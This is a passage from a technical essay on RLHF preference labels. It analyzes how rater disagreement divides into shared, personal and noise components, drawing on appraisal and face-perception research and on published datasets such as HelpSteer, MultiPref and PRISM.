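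Hoffman and Woehr did not model individual raters separately, so their results provide little evidence about one boss's private opinion, which is a much larger part of a rating. Lance and colleagues cite older evidence closer to this question. In a 1991 study, raters' overall scores correlated at 0.57 with the part of their general impression that was based on performance, and at 0.19 with the part that was not. In a 1990 study, selection tests predicted ratings better when halo was stronger, which would be surprising if halo were only error. A 2003 study compared parents' and teachers' reports of children's attention problems and found that the differences between the two groups persisted over three months. The researchers took this as a sign that children behave differently at home and at school, but a parent's fixed bias would also persist.

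### Whether raters understand the question in the same way

Bosses and peers might also disagree because they mean different things by "leadership". Psychologists check for this with tests of measurement invariance. They model the answer that a rater in group $g$ gives to question $k$ as

$$X_{k} = \tau_{kg} + \lambda_{kg}F + e_{k}$$

where $F$ is the quality that the questions are meant to measure. The loading $\lambda_{kg}$ is how strongly answers to question $k$ depend on this quality in group $g$, and $\tau_{kg}$ is the group's starting level on that question. If bosses think leadership is mainly about setting goals and peers think it is mainly about listening, the question on goals will have a higher loading for bosses and the question on listening a higher loading for peers.

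According to Hoffman and Woehr, studies of 360-degree ratings have typically found that this model works equally well across roles. Raters in different roles therefore seem to share one concept of performance. They may still see different behavior or care about different parts of it, and Hoffman and Woehr could not tell which. Subordinates, for example, have more chances than peers to observe a manager's leadership, and leadership also matters more to them.

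### How the choice changes reliability

The table shows how much depends on this decision, using supervisor ratings that Jackson and colleagues reanalyzed. The ratings are the overall scores from their first sample, averaged over about two supervisors. The variance components are the same in every row, and only the part counted as signal changes.

| What counts as signal | Reliability |
|---|---|
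| Only what supervisors share | 0.50 |
| Also about a third of the stable rater effects | 0.67–0.69 |
| Also each supervisor's whole view of the particular manager, but not severity | 0.81 |
| All stable rater effects, including severity | nearly 1.00 |

The first two rows are Jackson and colleagues' estimates, and the other two follow from their components. The last row is high because averaging over many questions removes almost all the remaining noise. But the data cover only one round of ratings, so some of what looks stable may be a passing mood.

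Jackson and colleagues took the "third" from studies of assessment centers, where 34% to 38% of the variance in ratings came from candidates doing better in some exercises than in others. They used it to approximate how much of supervisors' disagreement reflects different working situations. The analogy is loose because the original figure is a share of all the variance in ratings, and they apply it to the rater effects alone. They say the estimate is not definitive and propose an experiment in which every rater judges employees in every working situation, which would separate differences between situations from differences between raters.

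Lance and colleagues recommend a type of estimate that counts nearly everything systematic in a rater's scores as reliable. It averages 0.89 in their sample of 520 managers. But a supervisor who consistently favors friends would also raise this estimate.

Which of these figures is the correct reliability depends on the purpose. A company that wants to compare managers across departments needs scores that a different supervisor would also give, so the 0.50 is appropriate. If the company is trying to predict whether a manager will get on with the same boss next year, that boss's personal view is part of what it wants to know. A manager who asks colleagues for feedback may be most interested in where they differ.

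The same reasoning applies to correcting a selection test. Dividing by $\sqrt{0.52}$ makes sense if the test is meant to predict what supervisors in general would agree on and does not also predict their private views. If it does predict those views, some of the original 0.29 comes from them, and the correction makes the test look better than it is.

### Four reasons for disagreeing about a response

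Developers face the same choice with preference labels, but the argument that raters see different behavior is weaker here because they usually read the same text. They can still notice different things, such as a bug that a programmer may spot and others miss, but they mostly differ in what they know, how they understand the task and what they want from an answer.

Ten raters can split six to four because four of them believe something false. The developer should then correct the labels, and should do so even when the mistaken raters are the majority. But a factual question can have more than one defensible answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, then joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. A rater could reasonably prefer either date, but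 preferring 1975 would be an error.

The same split may occur because raters read the instructions differently. When asked which answer about the necklaces is more "helpful", one rater may look for the most complete answer and another for the quickest. Invariance tests cannot detect this from a single overall choice because they need several questions about the same quality. A developer could check whether length predicts some raters' choices better than others', but a difference could reflect either how raters read "helpful" or their taste.

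Rewriting the instructions and collecting the labels again would help separate disagreement caused by unclear wording from disagreement caused by different preferences. If raters agree more once the instructions define "helpful", the original wording was probably part of the problem. But they may agree only because they are following the new rule. If the instructions tell them to favor short answers, raters who prefer long ones will comply, and their labels will no longer record their preferences.

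Raters differ in taste even when they all understand the task. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, give an example from the MultiPref data in which a user asks for five blue cocktails. One response starts with a recipe and the other with a friendly introduction, and two annotators disagree about which is better. Neither annotator needs correcting, and a model could give each user the style they like.

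Personalization works less well for differences of values. In a 2024 survey of Malaysian youth that Chua and colleagues cite, 49% supported continued privileges for the Bumiputera, the country's Malay and indigenous groups, and 48% supported equal treatment regardless of race and religion. A model could tell each user what that user already believes, but many people would object to this. Some rules, such as when a model should help someone obtain private information about another person, also affect people who aren't using the model. Somebody has to choose one rule for everyone, and counting the labels of the raters a developer happened to hire is a poor way to choose it.

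All four kinds of disagreement can be stable. A rater with a mistaken belief will make the same choice next week, and so will a rater with a strong taste for short answers. A variance analysis counts both toward the personal component, so a developer who measures that component precisely still won't know how much of it to keep. Asking raters to explain their choices helps somewhat, but Xu and colleagues note that the explanations do not fully separate errors from legitimate differences.

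### The case for preserving disagreement

Researchers in language processing use the term "human label variation" for disagreement that does not come from mistakes. According to Xu and colleagues, researchers first discarded this disagreement as noise and later used it as a signal to improve their models. Xu and colleagues want researchers to treat it as a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself, because it reflects the variety of human values.

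Researchers have proposed that developers recruit raters as carefully as a survey recruits respondents, publish each rater's labels, collect scores as well as choices, and record ties separately. Two indifferent raters agree with each other, but they may appear to disagree if the form makes them choose.

Chua and colleagues tried to measure how much information is lost when only one winning response is recorded per prompt. Twenty Malaysian participants judged responses to 107 prompts on locally relevant topics, with three people marking each prompt's three responses as acceptable or not. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority. Choosing one winner per prompt made response A look dominant, with 57 wins against 36 for B and 14 for C, but majorities accepted A on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73.

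Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they judged. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The observed 79% therefore doesn't show that the responses appealed to different cultural groups, and three people who accept the same two responses are not disagreeing. A's lead over B probably comes largely from how the researchers broke ties, since the two had almost equal support.

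The study does show that a forced choice hides whether the losing response was acceptable. This matters most when developers keep only the winner, because a reward model trained on the individual choices can still give two responses similar scores if raters are evenly split. Chua and colleagues also concede that losing responses are not always valid, and that the scores alone are not enough to identify the valid ones.

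Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that preserving disagreement takes more resources and that some situations require a single decision. They suggest following the example of courts, which issue one binding ruling but publish dissenting opinions. Their larger claim, that variation is valuable in itself, is a moral position that label data cannot confirm. It also applies only to legitimate differences, so somebody must first decide which differences those are. Publishing individual labels at least lets other people examine that decision. HelpSteer2 originally gave only the average of its annotators' scores, but a later version includes each annotator's scores.

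## From scores to choices between two responses

The appraisal studies analyze scores, but most preference labels are choices between two responses. A rater's severity does not affect which response they choose. The additive model shows how much difference this makes.

### Which rater effects cancel

Suppose that rater $j$ forms a private score for each of two responses and picks the higher one. The choice then depends only on the difference between the scores:

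$$X_{1j} - X_{2j} = (a_1 - a_2) + (c_{1j} - c_{2j}) + (e_{1j} - e_{2j})$$

The overall average $\mu$ and the rater's severity $b_j$ appear in both scores, so they cancel. The shared component, the personal component and noise remain.

Among the invented raters, Ruth is strict and Ines is lenient. Ruth's scores for response A average 5, and Ines's scores for response C average 6. Anyone who had only those two numbers would pick C, although the three raters together give A an average of 7 and C an average of 5. Correcting for each rater's severity raises Ruth's average for A to 6 and lowers Ines's average for C to 5. A comparison doesn't need this correction, because the same person judges both responses.

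Generalizability theory distinguishes relative error from absolute error. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as graders, defines relative error as the components that change the order of responses. Absolute error also includes the components that move all scores up or down. A choice between two responses contains only relative error. The tutorial also warns that measured reliability goes up if every grader rewards something irrelevant, such as length. Comparisons don't remove this bias, because it is part of the component that graders share.

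Raters also differ in how much of the scale they use. If one rater's scores are spread twice as widely as another's, the difference between two responses' scores doubles but keeps its sign. Any positive stretch therefore leaves the choice unchanged, and Raj proves the equivalent result for a reward model's predictions of each rater's scores. This holds when the stretch applies to the whole score, including the noise. A rater who reacts more strongly to the responses but has no more noise than other people will choose more consistently.

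Habits of scale use can return when the form asks for more than a choice. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats a strong preference as a difference that exceeds some threshold $c$. With noise that follows a logistic curve, the probability of a strong preference for the first response is

$$P = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta - c}{q}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward and $q$ is the size of the noise for that prompt. A threshold of zero gives an ordinary choice, and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model with rewards measured in units of noise. But raters may set the threshold in different places. Someone who readily calls a response "much better" has a low threshold, and someone who often declares a tie needs a larger difference before choosing at all.

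*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which compares the two formats for judgments of aesthetic quality, shows both effects. When annotators gave scores from 1 to 5, their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of each annotator's scores that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. When they compared pairs, each annotator's ranking was closer to the group's, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.92, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for scores. But some annotators never declared a tie, while one declared ties for 26% of the pairs.

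### Whether raters agree more when they compare

*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) converted each annotator's scores into choices by taking every pair of items with different scores and recording which item scored higher. Annotators agreed more in direct comparisons than in these converted choices. Differences in severity and scale use could explain why comparisons would agree better than raw scores, but not why they would agree better than converted ones. Seeing two items side by side may therefore also reduce noise, perhaps because raters don't have to remember what a 3 meant an hour earlier.

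Earlier studies also favor comparisons. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), participants who judged computer-generated gestures agreed more when they compared pairs than when they used a rating scale, and took 25 seconds per judgment instead of 31. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) notes that annotators often prefer one part of a scale, such as the middle, and that paired comparison avoids this problem. But the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of items, so the study instead showed annotators four English terms at a time and asked which was most positive and which was least positive. Three such judgments per term gave scores as reliable as ten ratings per term.

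The evidence for preference labels is less consistent. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 survey that found preferences more reliable than ratings and a 2025 study that found the two about equally reliable.

### From variance shares to agreement

Suppose that 25% of the variance in a score comes from the shared component, 25% from severity, 30% from the personal component and 20% from noise. Severity cancels in the difference between two independent scores, and the variance of each other part doubles, so the total is 2 × (25 + 30 + 20) = 150. The doubling does not affect each remaining part's share of the total.

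| Part | Share of a score | Share of a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Shared component | 25% | 33% |
| Severity | 25% | 0% |
| Personal component | 30% | 40% |
| Noise | 20% | 27% |

Comparisons enlarge the shared and personal components in the same proportion, so personal taste still explains more of these comparisons than the shared component does.

Developers observe only the choices, so they need to convert these shares into agreement rates. When two raters compare the same pair, their score differences have only the shared component in common, so the correlation between them is 25/75, or 0.33. When one rater compares the pair twice, the two score differences also have that rater's personal taste in common, so the correlation is 55/75, or 0.73.

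To turn a correlation $\rho$ into an agreement rate, we assume that the score differences are normally distributed with mean zero. We rescale them to a standard deviation of 1 and write the first rater's difference as $U$ and the second's as $\rho U + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,V$, where $U$ and $V$ are independent standard normal variables. Each pair of responses is then a point $(U, V)$ on a plane, equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin.

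The first rater picks one response if the point is on one side of the line $U = 0$, and the other response if it is on the other side. The second rater's choice depends in the same way on the line $\rho U + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,V = 0$. The two lines cross at an angle $\theta$ whose cosine is $\rho$. The raters disagree when the point lies in one of the two opposite wedges between the lines. Together the wedges take up $2\theta$ of the full circle of $2\pi$, so the probability of disagreement is $\theta/\pi$. The probability of agreement is therefore

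$$A = 1 - \frac{\arccos(\rho)}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(\rho)}{\pi}$$

With no correlation, two raters agree half the time by chance. With a correlation of 0.5, they agree two-thirds of the time. In the example, two raters agree about 61% of the time, and one rater judging the same pair twice makes the same choice about 76% of the time.

The formula also works in reverse:

$$\rho = \sin\!\big(\pi(A - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

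A developer who knows both agreement rates can therefore estimate the split without any scores. An agreement of 61% between raters gives a correlation of 0.34, which is the shared part. A retest agreement of 76% gives a correlation of 0.73. The difference, 0.39, is the personal part, and the remaining 0.27 is noise. These figures match the table apart from rounding. This method cannot estimate severity, because severity does not affect the choices.

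Agreement rates can make the shared component look smaller than it is. An agreement rate of 61% is only 22% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, but it corresponds to a correlation of 0.33. De Langis and colleagues had three annotators compare each of 1,000 pairs for helpfulness and found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For a choice between two options, this corresponds to about 63% agreement and, if the assumptions hold, a correlation of about 0.4.

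### What the formula assumes

The derivation treats a choice as a comparison of two private scores, but people do not always choose this way. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite experiments on preference reversals, in which people choose A over B but give B the higher score. Some mismatches have a simpler cause, such as whole-number scores that hide small differences a side-by-side comparison can reveal. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compares helpfulness scores with direct choices for the same responses. When two responses had equal scores, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. In another 7.4% of samples, annotators had no overall preference even though the scores differed by at least one point. The paper attributes these cases to disagreements that canceled out when it averaged the annotators' preferences.

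The formula also requires independent noise. Some dependence is harmless, such as a bad mood that lowers both private scores equally and so cancels, just as severity does. But a passing state can also change what a rater prefers. A tired rater might favor short answers for a whole session. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes shifts in the rater's state as an alternative to the usual assumption of random noise around a fixed preference. In a retest within the same session, such a shift would look like stable taste, and more labels from that session would not average it out. Retest agreement would also be too high if raters remembered their first answer and repeated it.

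A rater may also have no preference at all. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on. But they point out that models of noisy preferences do not distinguish this person from one who has no opinion and answers because the task requires it, or from one whose choice depends on the wording or the order of presentation.

Forcing a rater to choose between two responses they find equal adds noise. If the form allows ties and the analyst discards them, the remaining pairs are the clearer ones, so agreement rises even though the raters' preferences have not changed.

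Finally, the formula's normal distribution implies that pairs range smoothly from close to obvious. Suppose instead that everyone agrees on half the pairs and guesses on the other half. Both agreement rates are then 75%, and the formula gives a shared component of 71%, no personal component and 29% noise. It is right that there is no personal component, but the shared component is actually 100% in one half of the data and 0% in the other.

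### What the appraisal figures imply for choices

The best-known appraisal percentages cannot be used directly for choices because they usually merge severity with the personal component. Scullen and colleagues, for example, reported rater effects of 62% and 53%. When the same rater chooses between two employees, the rater effect would disappear if it were all severity and remain in full if none of it were. These two extremes give bounds for the choice.

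In the sample with the 62% rater effect, general performance, performance on a dimension and the source effect make up a shared component of 30%, and random error is 11%. If the rater effect is all severity, the shared component is 30 out of the remaining 41, or 73%. If none of it is severity, the shared component is 30 out of 103, or 29%. The published shares add up to 103%, presumably because of rounding.

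| Rater effect in scores | Assumption | Shared part of a comparison | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | All severity | 73% | 76% |
| 62% | No severity | 29% | 59% |
| 53% | All severity | 64% | 72% |
| 53% | No severity | 31% | 60% |

The source effect counts as shared here because the calculation compares two raters in the same role, such as two bosses. If the raters had different roles, the source effect would count as disagreement, and the shared part would be between 20% and 51% in the first sample and 24% and 50% in the second.

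These bounds are too wide to be very useful, but the few studies that measured severity separately narrow them considerably. In the first sample of the supervisor reanalysis by Jackson and colleagues, about 30% of the variance in one supervisor's score on a dimension was shared with other supervisors, or 39% without the severity terms. In the results of O'Neill and colleagues, taken from the 2020 review by Jackson and colleagues, the shared part rises from 29% of a score to 39% of a comparison. Both results imply that two supervisors choosing between the same two employees would agree about 63% of the time.

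When supervisors choose between two randomly selected employees, removing severity therefore still leaves about 60% of the comparison that a second supervisor would not share. Raters of AI responses could agree more than supervisors do, because they all read the same text, or less, because the two responses may differ less than two employees do.

### Pairs that are close in quality

The worked example draws the two responses at random from everything the raters scored, but in preference data both usually answer the same prompt. Anything that raises or lowers the scores of all responses to that prompt therefore cancels out when the two are compared. For instance, if a question is easy and every model answers it well, the high scores add to the variance between responses in a data set of scores, but they don't help anyone choose between two answers to that question.

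If half of the shared variance in the example comes from such differences between prompts, the shared part of a comparison falls from 33% to 20%, and agreement between raters falls from 61% to 56%. The personal component can also shrink. If both responses are long and formal, a rater's dislike of that style applies equally to each. Noise does not shrink in the same way, since raters can still misread or overlook something.

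| Differences between the responses | Shared | Personal | Noise | Two raters agree | One rater agrees on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the worked example | 33% | 40% | 27% | 61% | 76% |
| Half the shared variance | 20% | 48% | 32% | 56% | 74% |
| Half the shared and personal variance | 26% | 32% | 42% | 58% | 70% |
| A quarter of the shared and personal variance | 19% | 22% | 59% | 56% | 63% |

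The second and fourth rows have the same agreement between raters, but in the second the raters have fairly firm tastes that differ, while in the fourth the responses are so close that much of each choice is chance. Only the retest distinguishes the two cases. Low agreement on a data set of similar responses is therefore weak evidence that raters have strong personal tastes.

Reading data from de Langis and colleagues suggest that at least some disagreements are close calls. The researchers tracked what annotators read by having them move the mouse over blurred text to reveal it. Annotators who disagreed read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word, compared with 315) and more often went back and forth between the two responses. The researchers interpret this as indecision, although the similarity in meaning between two responses did not predict how often annotators reread them. But two responses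 can differ greatly in content and still be equally good.

### Position habits and skipped text

Comparisons also add influences that single scores do not have. One is a habit of favoring the response in a particular position, such as the first or the one on the right. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, trace the observation that screen position affects answers back to 1969. In the simplest version, a rater adds a fixed amount $h_j$ to the difference in reward:

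$$P(\text{first response chosen}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2 + h_j)$$

Like severity, $h_j$ depends only on the rater, but subtraction does not remove it. It matters most when the two rewards are nearly equal.

For human raters of AI responses, the measured position effects are small. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators favored the second response by 5.1 percentage points. The paper suggests that the later response may have made a stronger impression or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Only the first explanation would be a position bias. De Langis and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by randomizing which side each response appeared on, and they found no significant preference for either side (p = 0.593). With nearly 3,000 choices, that p-value corresponds to a split of about 50.5% to 49.5%. Their interface may have encouraged unusually careful reading, though,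 and a nearly even split could hide opposite biases in individual raters.

The effect of a much stronger position habit on agreement would depend on the order in which raters see the responses. If every rater in the worked example picks the second response 60% of the time, two raters agree about 62% of the time when they see the responses in the same order and about 58% when they see them in opposite orders. Retest agreement is about 77% if the order stays the same and 71% if it is reversed. A retest that always keeps the original order therefore makes position habits look like stable taste.

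Researchers can measure each person's position habit by showing them the same pairs in both orders. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) did this with 15 pairs of model outputs, then computed the proportion of biased choices for each annotator. Random inconsistency can inflate this proportion. A rater with no position habit but a retest agreement of 76% would change their mind on 24% of the pairs, and so choose the same side both times. These choices would fall about equally on both sides, whereas a real habit would produce more on one side.

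Randomizing the order of the responses separately for each rater stops a habit of choosing by position from favoring particular responses, but the habit still adds noise. Bugakova and colleagues instead estimate the influence of position and similar factors together with the quality of the items. On real data sets, their model ranked items more accurately than earlier methods that ignored these factors.

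Raters can also stop reading a response once the other one looks better. The annotators in the mouse-tracking study skipped about 22 words of the response they rejected and 16 words of the one they chose, mostly toward the end. A strong final paragraph may therefore count for little if the opening is weak. But annotators who disagreed had read 57% of the text and those who agreed had read 58%, so the study provides no evidence that skipping text caused the disagreements.

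## How much of a preference label is shared, personal or noise

As the previous section showed, a developer can divide a choice into its three parts by converting two agreement rates into correlations, one between different raters and one between the same rater's first and second judgments:

$$\text{shared} = \rho_{\text{between}}, \qquad \text{personal} = \rho_{\text{within}} - \rho_{\text{between}}, \qquad \text{noise} = 1 - \rho_{\text{within}}$$

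Many studies report how often raters agree with each other. Very few report how often raters agree with themselves, and hardly any report both.

### A method from research on faces

In 2006, the psychologist Hönekopp used this reasoning to measure how much people agree on facial beauty. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) reports that Hönekopp found about as much private taste as shared taste. Leder and colleagues applied the same method to abstract art and found that private taste was especially strong.

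Martinez, Funk and Todorov restated the method in 2020 in terms of variance components. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* describes their version as having one component for the face, one for the judge and one for the interaction between them.

The judge component, which reflects how high or low each judge scores overall, is harder to interpret. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* points out that a judge who gives low scores throughout may find people less attractive or may just use the scale differently. The study therefore counts only the interaction between the judge and the person being judged as personal. Choices between two responses avoid this problem because a rater's overall tendency to score high or low cancels out.

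The split also depends on the task. According to *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces*, the shared part is larger than the personal part for simple judgments, such as how masculine a face looks, and smaller for complex ones, such as how trustworthy it looks. The shared part is also larger when the faces vary more. Judging helpfulness is probably more like judging trustworthiness than masculinity, and two answers to the same prompt are often alike, so both findings suggest a modest shared part for preference labels. But the same study found more shared variance when people answered yes or no than when they used a scale with several points, and most preference labels are two-way choices.

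### How often raters agree with each other

The best-known early figures on rater agreement come from OpenAI and Anthropic. In its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI reported that the labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The same year, Anthropic reported about 63% agreement between its researchers and the crowdworkers who labeled data for its assistant. These rates correspond to correlations of 0.65 and 0.40.

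Newer data sets usually report the quadratic weighted kappa, which suits labels that record the strength of a preference. It compares how far apart two raters' labels are for the same pair of responses with how far apart they would be by chance:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{E\big[(X-Y)^2\big]}{E\big[(X-Y')^2\big]}$$

$X$ and $Y$ are two raters' labels for the same pair, and $Y'$ is a label for another pair picked at random. If both raters' labels have the same average and variance $\sigma^2$, the top of the fraction is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$ and the bottom is $2\sigma^2$, so kappa equals the correlation $\rho$ between the raters. A weighted kappa is therefore a rough estimate of the shared part. It will be somewhat low if raters who favor the same response often differ about how much better it is.

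Zhang and colleagues calculated a kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. For HelpSteer2, they derived each annotator's preference from the difference between two overall scores. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later data set with 40,476 comparisons, reports a kappa of 0.890. The table converts each figure into the other form.

| Raters | Correlation | Agreement on a two-way choice |
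|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training labelers | 0.65 | 73% |
| Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers | 0.40 | 63% |
| MultiPref | 0.27 | 59% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.39 | 63% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 0.89 | 85% |

The gap in kappa between HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 is suspiciously large. Some of it may be real, because specialists in science, programming or a particular language labeled 54% of HelpSteer3, and they may agree more about what makes an answer correct. But kappa was above 0.8 in every part of HelpSteer3, including the general part.

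Keeping only the labels that agree most can also raise measured agreement. For the original HelpSteer2 scores, kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 at first and 0.706 in the final version. Up to five annotators scored each response, and the developers kept only the three who agreed most (*HelpSteer2*, 2024). If five people chose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three would always make the same choice, so keeping the three most similar labels would produce perfect agreement. The effect is weaker for scores on a five-point scale, but selection still raises agreement. If the developers of HelpSteer3 selected labels in a similar way, its 0.89 overstates how much two ordinary annotators agree.

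Scores for single responses show an equally wide range. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 AI responses, and the correlation between two raters averaged 0.967 and never fell below 0.939. That leaves about 3% of the variance for personal taste and noise together. Such high agreement is plausible if some responses were plainly good and others plainly bad, but we can learn little from it about choices between two competent answers.

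Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, provide a rare crossed design. Twelve graduate students scored the same 150 items, with 25 from each of six benchmarks. The published reliabilities describe the average of all 12 students, which hides most of the disagreement. For an average of $k$ raters with reliability $R_k$, the reliability of one rater is

$$R_1 = \frac{R_k}{k - (k-1)R_k}$$

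For all 150 items on a scale from 0 to 5, the panel's reliability of 0.957 implies 0.65 for a single student. The benchmarks differ considerably:

| Benchmark | What the students judged | Average of 12 | One student |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity of a text | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| MoralChoice | Ethics of a decision | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| SummEval | Quality of a summary | 0.93 | 0.53 |
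| MT-Bench | Quality of an AI answer | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness of an answer | 0.88 | 0.38 |

MT-Bench is closest to preference data, and its 0.43 is near the estimates for HelpSteer2 and for Anthropic's raters. The 0.43 isn't exactly comparable, because it includes rater severity and differences between prompts, which would both cancel out in a choice between two answers to one prompt.

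Agreement is lowest on truthfulness, which has little to do with taste. Li and colleagues note that the students found such items hard to score without reference information. Some of the disagreement that would count as personal in a variance analysis probably comes from differences in what the students knew.

### How often raters agree with themselves

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small retest of preference labels from a study of chatbots that remember their users. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The chatbot had access to personal facts about the participant for only one answer in each pair. After three days, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of them (68%).

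This rate corresponds to a correlation of 0.54, which would mean 46% of a choice is noise. But with only 75 comparisons, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and the correlation from 0.23 to 0.78. The real uncertainty is larger because the comparisons come from just ten people.

The way the study counted ties also lowers the agreement rate. All 75 original choices favored one answer, but on the repeat a participant could rate the two about the same, which the study counted as a failure to repeat the choice. In the main data, 18% of judgments were ties. If the repeats had the same share and we count each tie as half a match, agreement rises to 77% and the correlation to 0.75. Noise would then make up 25% of a choice instead of 46%. The repeats probably had fewer ties, since the participants had preferred one answer the first time.

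Participants repeated 74% of the choices in which they had called one answer "much better" and 59% of those in which they had called it "slightly better". The researchers therefore tested their reward model only on strong preferences. People would be expected to repeat strong preferences more often, but in a sample of this size the difference could be due to chance (p is about 0.17).

The reward model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences, close to the 74% rate at which participants repeated them. A model could still exceed the retest rate, because noise affects both judgments in a retest but only one in a prediction. If a person's two judgments correlate at $\rho$, a perfect predictor of the person's stable preference would correlate at $\sqrt{\rho}$ with either one. Here, such a predictor would be right about 81% of the time.

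The study can't separate shared from personal preferences because each participant judged answers to their own questions. It also screened 100 candidate pairs per participant and kept the 15 with the largest differences due to memory, so the retest rate may not apply to ordinary pairs.

### Whether an inconsistent answer is a preference

Ghafouri and colleagues criticize preference labels more fundamentally, drawing on survey research that includes a 1964 study by Philip Converse. Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway.

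The paper distinguishes four types of rater response. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference and responds only because the task requires it. A constructed preference is one that the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out. A measurement artifact results from careless reading or confusion about the task. A genuine preference may be weak, but it usually persists over time and across equivalent wordings.

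Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these types in PRISM, a data set in which people score AI responses on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which the same person had scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt at least twice, with scores at least 15 points apart. They sorted these cases by hand.

| Type | Cases | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 | An ordinary reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 |
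| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | 31.0 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | A reply that agreed with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often. The selection excluded repeats with a gap below 15 points, so nobody can calculate a retest correlation from the remaining 44. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The cases are also not independent, since one person's three scores for the reply to "Hello" can form up to three pairs.

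The finding that 57% were non-attitudes depends on the researchers' judgment of what people could plausibly care about. They coded each case for the type of content and for whether a stable preference about it was plausible, then used these codes to assign its category. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were classed as non-attitudes. This follows largely from the coding rules, though the researchers treat it as support for the categories. A person might also score the same greeting differently because PRISM participants often see several models' replies together. An ordinary greeting may deserve 50 next to a warmer one and 100 next to a broken one.

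### Similar prompts as substitutes for repeats

Because exact repeats are rare, Ghafouri and colleagues also compared scores that the same person gave for similar prompts. They measured similarity with a language model that represents each text as a list of numbers, and called two scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In their main results, 19.9% of pairs in PRISM (136 of 683) and 35.7% in PluriHarms (240 of 673) were inconsistent. PluriHarms is a data set in which 100 people scored how harmful prompts are.

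The PRISM figure is uncertain. A robustness check in the appendix, with the same similarity threshold, gives 54.9% of 43,933 pairs. The main table seems to mix the two analyses, because it lists an average gap of 23.7 points for PRISM. If 80% of the gaps were below 15 points, the other 20% would have to average at least 59 points to produce that average, but the 44 identical cases averaged only 35.

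The higher rate is not a retest rate either. Of 135 inconsistent pairs with identical prompts, only 65 also had identical responses. In the other 70, the person scored two different answers to the same question. Someone who gives 80 to a good answer and 40 to a bad one is expressing a preference, but an inconsistency rate that includes such pairs counts it as instability. The appendix analysis matches pairs by prompt, so it probably includes many of them, which would explain why its rate rises only from 54.0% to 55.0% as the required similarity increases from loosely related prompts to identical ones.

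The threshold also affects the result. Ghafouri and colleagues chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. In a normal distribution, about 32% of values lie more than one standard deviation from the mean, however large that standard deviation is. A rate near 36% is therefore weak evidence of whether people are consistent.

PluriHarms examined seven pairs of similar prompts. The researchers judged three pairs equivalent, so each person should give both prompts about the same score. In the other four pairs, one prompt was supposed to be more harmful. A person's scores for two equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. For the other pairs, 7.9% of people scored the supposedly milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points.

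One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse, and some of these decisions are disputable. For example, two prompts labeled equivalent ask how to manipulate a nuclear reactor. The first asks how to override controls to "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms", and the second asks for a plan to maximize power while suppressing automatic shutdown. On average, people scored the first 79.6 and the second 64.7. Either the wording affected many people in the same way or they saw a real difference between the requests. In both cases, much of the gap comes from a reaction that raters share, so it isn't evidence that individuals answer at random.

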